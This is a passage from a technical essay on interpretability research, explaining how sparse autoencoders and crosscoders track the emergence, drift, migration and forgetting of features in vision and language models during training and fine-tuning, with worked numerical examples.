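A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that a class's score is the sum of each feature's activation times the strength of its link to that class. A photograph of a globe thistle activates "spiky ball" at 3 and "purple" at 2. If these features have links of 0.2 and 0.1 to "globe thistle", that class scores 0.8. If their links to "artichoke" are 0.3 and 0.1, "artichoke" scores 1.1, and the model chooses it incorrectly. Raising the link between "spiky ball" and "globe thistle" to 0.4 increases the thistle's score to 1.4, which corrects the answer without changing what the image network detects.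 Since MaPLe also adapts the text network, it can change links in roughly this way.

Lim and colleagues attribute "the majority" of the gains to existing concepts, but they give no percentage. The improvement rate in their table, 72.69% for Flowers102, is the share of CLIP's errors that adaptation removed, or (88.07 − 56.32) ÷ (100 − 56.32), not the share of the gains due to existing concepts. One could estimate the share due to new links by combining the original image network with the adapted text network and measuring how much of the gain remains.

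The design also makes new concepts hard to find. All of CLIP's weights are frozen, and PatchSAE can only detect features already in its dictionary. To check whether the fixed dictionary was hiding new features, Lim and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a CLIP adapted to ImageNet, and the masking test gave similar results. But the first dictionary also came from ImageNet photographs, and adapting CLIP to ImageNet had hardly changed its most active features. EuroSAT would have been a better choice, because satellite images are unlike most of CLIP's training data and four new features per class appeared there even with the original dictionary.

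On the other half of the classes, which MaPLe had not trained on, accuracy fell in four of the 11 datasets, including from 62.4% to 55.8% in EuroSAT. This fits the idea of new links, since links tuned to one set of classes may not suit another, whereas better detection of visual concepts should also help with unfamiliar classes.

### When all of CLIP's weights can change

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found something quite different in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They used the same size of CLIP but fine-tuned the whole image network on ImageNet. An autoencoder trained on the original network measured how many of its active features were still active afterwards. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three ways of limiting the change:

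| Method | Features kept | Similarity to original (CKA) | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.40 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 0.43 | 0.83 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in the output vector | 0.67 | 1.00 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty on activating new features (SAE-FT) | 0.78 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

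The altered versions of ImageNet include sketches and other unusual images. CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images relative to each other.

Morelli and colleagues go too far when they write that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts. The old dictionary fitted the new network so badly that its reconstruction was worse than outputting nothing, so its features are no longer good evidence of what the network detects. The dictionary would also have failed if fine-tuning had merely rotated the vectors, which loses no information. CKA ignores rotations, so the drop to 0.40 shows that something more than a rotation happened. But stretching some directions and shrinking others would also lower CKA, and a linear readout could undo those changes.

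Both penalized networks (the last two rows) kept most of their features and were more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinarily fine-tuned one, so most of the disruption was unnecessary for learning the task. SAE-FT is built to reuse existing features, so its 0.78 isn't evidence that networks tend to do so on their own, but its accuracy shows that reuse is enough to learn the task. In one example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate ship feature was now more active.

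Full fine-tuning can distort pretrained representations and make a network less reliable on unusual images. LoRA, a popular alternative, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Comparisons of the two methods often used different learning rates, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method itself. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared them at equal learning rates in 80 runs on satellite and pet photographs. LoRA generally preserved substantially more of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset not used for fine-tuning.

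Even full fine-tuning may leave the main directions in the weights almost unchanged. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined the matrices that determine what CLIP's attention heads, which move information between image patches, add to the image representation. Fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds hardly altered the matrices' main directions, with or without LoRA. The small changes in the weights did match the task, with descriptions such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset and "english bulldog" for pets.

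A matching description doesn't prove that a change matters. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) tested this in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* by fine-tuning the last six blocks of CLIP and then undoing selected changes. On a set of artificial financial charts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Undoing the changes to those attention matrices didn't affect accuracy, which suggests they were irrelevant, but keeping only those changes and undoing all the others preserved 81% of the gain. The changes to each block's multilayer perceptron preserved 99% on their own.

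On the charts, either set of changes could largely replace the other. Across all five settings, the attention changes alone recovered between 43% and 87% of the gain. The other set compensated less fully in recognizing aircraft, where undoing the attention changes lowered performance by 6.1 points. Undoing an important change, as Park and colleagues did with ConceptEvo, can therefore make it look unimportant if the network has learned the same thing twice.

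### Forgotten concepts and concepts that are harder to read

The older explanation of which features survive is based on depth. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, citing work from 2014 by Yosinski and others: early layers stay stable, and forgetting happens mainly in the last ones. Their own framework looks at individual features instead, which they treat as directions in a layer's activation space. It distinguishes three ways in which fine-tuning can make the network worse at using a feature:

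- The feature fades, so the same image produces a weaker signal.
- It rotates toward another feature, which makes the two harder to tell apart.
- It remains intact, but later layers still look for it in its old direction or at its old strength.

The first two can reduce what they call the feature's capacity, which measures how cleanly a linear readout could extract it:

C<sub>i</sub> = (φ<sub>i</sub>·φ<sub>i</sub>)² ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> (φ<sub>i</sub>·φ<sub>j</sub>)²

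Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the feature's vector, and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Suppose there are only two features, each of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees. Their inner product is 0.5, so each has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.5, because its inner product with the other feature now equals its inner product with itself.

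In their simplified model, a feature that is never active on the new task receives no gradient and stays as it was, for the same reason that an inactive dog detector doesn't change. The most damage occurs when both tasks activate a feature but use it for different things. This suggests that very unfamiliar images could sometimes do less harm than moderately familiar ones. However, weight decay can make even unused features fade. If Khan and colleagues' object units rarely responded to retinal images, weight decay could explain some of the units' decline, but Khan and colleagues don't report how active the units were.

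Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, and tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints. Accuracy on earlier classes fell, while the overlap between features hardly changed. To test whether the last layer was just using the wrong directions for the features, they built a new classifier from the features' current directions. It restored accuracy for the first pair of classes but helped only slightly with the others, so they consider fading the main cause. The earlier layers gained capacity, contrary to the older view that early layers stay stable. They call these results preliminary because the experiment was small.

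*Lost or Hidden?* is more optimistic, because a linear readout could recover much of what seemed lost. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the first five fell from 93.3% to 66.9%, but no concept was completely lost. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a concept counted as lost only if a classifier trained to detect it missed every positive case. In a sequence of ten tasks, concepts became steadily harder to recover under ordinary fine-tuning.

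The two results may be compatible, because a weakened feature is still present and a readout trained on the old images can amplify it. Masip and colleagues' classifier followed the features' new directions but did not compensate for their lower strength. Fitting a linear readout to their transformer would show whether the earlier classes were forgotten or their features had only become too weak for the existing classifier to use.

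## Following sparse features through training instead of units

Unit 15 of AlexNet changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, but we can't tell from its label history whether the network stopped representing white dogs or other units took over. Later work therefore follows sparse features, which are directions in a layer's activation space. A direction can combine any number of units, so a feature can keep its meaning while the units that make it up change.

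### Why single units are not enough

One unit may respond to several concepts, and one concept may be spread over many units. Rotating a layer has both effects, as does superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Masip and colleagues explain that superposition is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

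Take an invented layer with two units and three concepts:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose unit A responds to dogs and horses, and unit B responds to water and horses, so neither responds only to horses. A photograph that activates both units at 0.7 could equally well show a horse, or a dog and some water, each weakly present. But if most photographs contain only a few of all possible concepts, the horse is the better guess because it explains both activations with one concept. Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption, and they also have to learn the directions in activation space that represent concepts.

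### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>dec</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W<sub>dec</sub>, called its decoder vector, is the feature's direction in the layer. Training adjusts the weight matrices and the bias terms b so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of z are nonzero. To keep that number small, one can add a penalty on the activations to the loss, or use TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

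Each autoencoder has its own dictionary, and the order of the features in it is arbitrary. Feature 500 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 500 in an autoencoder trained on the next. (Sparse CLIP avoids this problem because its own output coordinates are sparse, so their indices stay the same throughout training.)

### Separate dictionaries disagree

Matching features by what they respond to does not fully solve the problem, because different autoencoders can find different features in the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than autoencoders with an activation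 penalty did, even at the same sparsity.

This makes a low match rate between two checkpoints hard to interpret. If 25% of the features at epoch 100 have a match at epoch 200, but two dictionaries trained at epoch 100 also share only 30% of their features, almost all of the apparent 75% turnover could come from the autoencoders. Training a second dictionary at the same checkpoint is therefore an essential control.

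Features that fail to reappear tend to be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independent run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they can capture real structure. Two dictionaries may span the same plane in activation space with different pairs of directions, so no single feature matches even though the plane does.

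*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint and layer of several language models. It then pairs the features of neighboring checkpoints one to one to maximize total similarity, and accepts pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. An unbroken chain of pairs is a feature's lineage. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If 95% of features were matched at each step and failures were independent, only 36% would still have an unbroken lineage after 20 steps.

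### Features that move between layers

Järve and colleagues combined two ways of matching in their study of a vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. The network has 12 layers with 192 activations each, and reached 72.55% accuracy after 300 epochs on ImageNet. A vision transformer processes the image patches along with an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. They trained autoencoders on this vector alone. Each autoencoder had 960 features, with about 32 active per image.

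Take feature k from a reference point A, meaning one layer at one epoch. To find out whether it exists at another point B, Järve and colleagues compute two scores:

- For the fixed-dictionary score, they apply A's autoencoder to the activations at B and check whether feature k still responds to the same images.
- For the independent-dictionary score, they compare feature k with every feature of the autoencoder trained at B and take the best match.

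Both scores are Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of activations rank the images. The final score is the higher of the two:

r = max( ρ(z<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>, z<sub>k</sub><sup>B←A</sup>), max<sub>j</sub> ρ(z<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>, z<sub>j</sub><sup>B</sup>) )

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, z<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup> contains the feature's activations at A for all test images, and B←A means that A's autoencoder is applied to B's activations. If the network has rotated the feature to a new direction, the fixed dictionary will miss it, but the new dictionary may find it. The fixed dictionary may still detect a feature that is absent from the new one.

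Taking the higher score biases the comparison toward continuity. Chance adds little, because with 50,000 test images the best of 960 unrelated random features would typically correlate at less than 0.02. Similar features are a greater risk, since a detector for one breed of terrier could be mistaken for a detector for another. In one case that Järve and colleagues checked by eye, the matches looked right, because a layer 8 feature from epoch 1 and its best matches at later epochs all responded to tube-like objects.

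#### Measuring migration

A feature migrates if it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer during training. At each epoch, Järve and colleagues keep the layers where the feature's score exceeds half of its best score anywhere outside the reference point. They average those layers' numbers, giving slightly more weight to layers with higher scores. The drift is this average near the end of the feature's active period minus the average near the beginning. A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread over too many layers. It counts as stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its weighted activity within one layer of its main position.

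Features moved toward earlier layers much more often than toward deeper ones, mostly in the first part of training. The share moving deeper peaked at 4%. In the epochs and layers with the strongest migration, features moved an average of about 2.5 layers toward the input. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 gradually learned to compute its most important features in earlier layers.

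"Migration" can be a misleading word, because a feature can count as having migrated without leaving its old layer. If a feature is detectable only in layer 8 at first and equally detectable in layers 5 to 8 later, its average position falls from 8 to 6.5. If it also spends half its lifetime in each state, with equal scores, it passes the test for not being too spread out and would count as having migrated by 1.5 layers.

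Deeper layers stabilized earlier and more strongly than shallow ones, in the sense that their features stayed at the same depth. Zeiler and Fergus found that the lower layers of a convolutional network settled first, but they measured when a unit's pattern stopped changing, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

The number of class-specific features rose from 70 of 825 at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300. A single dictionary has only 960 features, so the total of 1,406 must combine at least two layers, and the rise doesn't show how any single layer changed. Järve and colleagues found no notable connection between a feature's type and how it migrated.

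#### Limits of the study

Järve and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the migration patterns depend on the particular training run or set of dictionaries. They stopped training the autoencoders after 150 epochs because training them to convergence would have taken too long. Reconstruction error was higher in deeper layers and later in training, so features might be harder to find there.

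They also warn that images with zero activation can distort the rank correlation. With 32 of 960 features active per image, an average feature is inactive on about 97% of images, which all tie for the lowest rank. The score then depends almost entirely on which images activate the feature rather than how strongly they do.

The team studied only the CLS token, not the image patches, which could show where a feature appears in the photograph. They left fine-tuning for future work. On a second dataset, made from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, the general pattern was similar, but movement toward earlier layers was most common in the later layers instead of the early ones.

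### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, describe the version that most checkpoint studies use. One runs the same input x through every checkpoint θ, collects the activations a<sup>θ</sup>(x), and computes a single list of feature activations from all of them:

f(x) = σ( Σ<sub>θ</sub> W<sub>enc</sub><sup>θ</sup> a<sup>θ</sup>(x) + b<sub>enc</sub> )

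â<sup>θ</sup>(x) = W<sub>dec</sub><sup>θ</sup> f(x) + b<sub>dec</sub><sup>θ</sup>

The function σ makes the list sparse. Every checkpoint has its own decoder, so feature i has one decoder vector per checkpoint but keeps the same index throughout. In its simplest form, the loss is

L = Σ<sub>θ</sub> ‖a<sup>θ</sup>(x) − â<sup>θ</sup>(x)‖² + λ Σ<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) ‖W<sub>dec,i</sub><sup>θ</sup>‖

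The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the length, or norm, of each active feature's decoder vector at every checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations from epoch 1, shrinking its epoch 1 vector toward zero lowers the loss. The norm therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

#### Reading emergence and decay

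These are invented decoder norms for three features of an image network:

| Feature | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The zigzag feature decays, the dog feature emerges around epoch 10, and the grass feature persists. If the dog feature has an activation of 2 on a photograph, it adds a vector of length 0.04 to the reconstruction at epoch 1 and one of length 1.8 at epoch 100.

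To compare just two checkpoints, researchers often use the relative decoder norm, which is a feature's decoder norm at the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at both. A value near 1 means that the feature is specific to the later checkpoint, a value near 0.5 means that both share it, and a value near 0 means that it is specific to the earlier one. For epochs 1 and 100, the value is 0.98 for dog (0.90 ÷ 0.92), 0.06 for zigzag and 0.5 for grass.

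The norm doesn't measure direction. Suppose the grass feature's decoder vector points entirely along unit 74 at epoch 1 and entirely along unit 108 at epoch 100. Its norm is still 0.70, so the layer represents grass as strongly as before. A researcher who tracked units would see one grass detector vanish and another appear. Detecting that the feature moved also requires comparing the directions of the decoder vectors. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for language models before and after fine-tuning, and sorts the shared features into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or turned in a new direction.

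#### How reliable the norms are

Ge and colleagues tested the decoder norms by training linear classifiers at each checkpoint to predict from the activations there whether a feature was active. The classifiers made fewer errors where the norm was higher (the average correlation between norm and error was −0.87), so the norm is a good guide to how easily a linear classifier can detect a feature.

Decoder norms are less reliable for weak features. Suppose a feature's activation is 1, its true strength at a checkpoint is s, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. If nothing else changes, the decoder norm n that minimizes (s − n)² + 0.4n is s − 0.2, or zero if s is smaller than 0.2. A feature with strengths of 0.2 before fine-tuning and 1.0 afterwards would get norms of 0 and 0.8. Its relative norm would be 1, the same as if fine-tuning had created it, even though a weak version already existed. Ge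 and colleagues use a different penalty that increases more slowly for strong activations, which should shrink strong features less.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cautions that the relative norm is noisy and that many features flagged as specific to one model are false discoveries, corresponding to concepts both models share. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model doesn't solve the problem, because shared concepts end up in the reserved parts too. The paper instead trains sparse features directly on the difference that fine-tuning makes to a layer's computation.

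### What language-model checkpoints show

Most crosscoder studies of training use language models, partly because suitable checkpoints are public. The Pythia models, for example, come with 154 checkpoints each.

#### When features emerge

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They found two main groups of features. Some were already present in the random starting weights, dipped around step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Many features also changed direction around that step, leaving their vectors before and after nearly perpendicular.

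After emerging, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum because Ge and colleagues chose many early checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at only 21 of the 32, or 66%. So these features, at least, rarely disappeared once the model had learned them.

Features that another language model scored as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The clearest examples are features with known functions. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

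Ge and colleagues found the broad pattern again in two Pythia models with different starting weights, in a GPT-2 model, and when they used a different text collection or only half the checkpoints.

#### Which features matter for a task

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Crosscoding Through Time* therefore measures how much each feature helps a model choose the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". It estimates how much worse the model would do if the feature's activation were zero, and then divides the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. These are the shares for some features of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training text:

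| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model's accuracy on such tasks rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same, but the features it relied on kept changing. The "man" feature mattered early, hardly mattered at 4 billion tokens, and mattered again at the end. To someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints, the feature would seem to have persisted throughout.

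The general move from word pieces to grammatical groups is also a change in which features matter. Individual crosscoder features didn't widen from one word to a whole group, because each feature has one set of activations for all checkpoints. The same applies to BLOOM, a multilingual model in which single-language features gave way to features shared by several languages. This shift resembles a split in reverse, and it happened much less for Hindi and Arabic than for languages such as French and Spanish. Much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from punctuation features.

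*Crosscoding Through Time* also warns that people used their own judgment to label the features, that the effects are gradient-based estimates, and that the results depend on the choice of checkpoints.

#### When the last layer lags behind

The choice of checkpoints had an even larger effect in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026), which applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. The study examined the unembedding matrix, the last layer of a language model, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row always belongs to the same token, so researchers know from the start what it is for. The open question is how the rows come to be organized.

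In three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The largest change fell in this window for 20 of the 21 fitted dictionaries and in an adjacent window for the other. The sharp change of direction that Ge and colleagues saw in a middle layer falls in the same period. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160M's training, a linear classifier could also use the matrix's rows to identify which tokens belonged to each of 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals.

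The histories of individual features were less robust. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features appeared to peak early and then decay. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. If AlexNet's early stages are equally brief, a study that starts saving checkpoints after the first epoch could miss an entire group of short-lived features.

He and colleagues also found that the last layer can hide what a network has already learned. By training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between singular and plural verbs no better than chance. Likewise, low accuracy at the start of fine-tuning an image network doesn't show that useful detectors are missing, because the new output layer is still random.

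### Crosscoders on image networks

Masip and colleagues seem to be the only team that has published a crosscoder study of an image network's checkpoints. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, and saved a checkpoint after each of the five pairs. Their crosscoder had 192 features for a layer with 128 activations and kept six features active at a time. They followed the five features that mattered most for each pair of classes.

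Many of the features that mattered for telling dogs from trucks responded to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, and still did so at later checkpoints. The features stayed active on the new classes, but their contributions to the predictions changed substantially. Masip and colleagues' theory predicts the most forgetting in this situation.

How the features change may depend on the output layer. The fading to which Masip and colleagues attributed most of the forgetting occurred when each pair of classes had its own output layer. When all ten classes shared one, the features faded less but overlapped more. Masip and colleagues trained one crosscoder for each of four networks, and they say they have not yet tested how much their conclusions depend on the crosscoder. Fitting several crosscoders to the same network would test this.

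The same method would suit the fine-tuning of AlexNet from ImageNet to Places. One could run photographs from both datasets through every checkpoint, train a crosscoder on conv5, and find the features for white dogs and waterfalls. Each feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint has an entry for unit 15. If the white-dog feature's decoder vector kept its norm while the entry for unit 15 shrank, the layer would still represent white dogs, but with other units. If the norm fell too, the layer would represent them more weakly than before.

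### What each method counts as a change

The same event in a network can look quite different depending on what one tracks:

| Method | Switch | Specialization | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units by index | A unit's label changes | A unit's label becomes narrower | Several units divide up one unit's old images |
| Separate dictionaries, matched | One lineage ends and another begins | A lineage continues while its images become more alike | One part continues the lineage and the others count as new |
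| One fixed dictionary | An old feature weakens, and a new one may have no entry | An old feature responds to fewer of its images | The new, narrower features may have no entry |
| Crosscoder | Two features change direction, so that a unit serves a different one | A broad feature decays and a narrow one emerges | A broad feature decays and several narrow ones emerge |

A fixed dictionary, like the one in PatchSAE, can miss new concepts and make a rotated feature look lost. Matching separately trained dictionaries can handle both problems, but a feature may seem to disappear only because an autoencoder failed to recover it.

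Matching also makes the line between specialization and replacement depend on how often one saves checkpoints. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for 3% of images. If it narrows to half of those images, its new activations correlate with the old ones at about 0.7. If it narrows to a quarter, the correlation is just under 0.5. *Features have life history* uses a cutoff of 0.5, so a feature that narrows to a quarter of its images between two checkpoints counts as one feature ending and another beginning. If there is another checkpoint in between, when the feature is on for half of its original images, both steps pass the cutoff and the feature counts as having specialized.

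A crosscoder can make a concept appear to split during training when it hasn't. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages of text, each in a different period of training. As they enlarged the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of such features grew, but after step 2,000 almost every checkpoint still used exactly one of them. The larger dictionary had given separate entries to successive versions of one concept, and the model hadn't divided it among several features at once. Ge and colleagues think the versions differed slightly, and they found this mainly among features that are active very often. Checking whether the new features exist at the same checkpoints, and whether the split remains with a smaller dictionary, would help distinguish a real split from this effect.

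Like ConceptEvo's map, a crosscoder can place a concept too early in training. It computes one activation for each feature from all checkpoints together, so a photograph may activate the dog feature only because the later checkpoints recognize the dog. If the network at epoch 1 responds to fur of any kind, the dog feature can get a sizable decoder vector for that epoch, unless a separate fur feature accounts for the response. One can test whether the network's activations at epoch 1 distinguish dogs from furry rugs.
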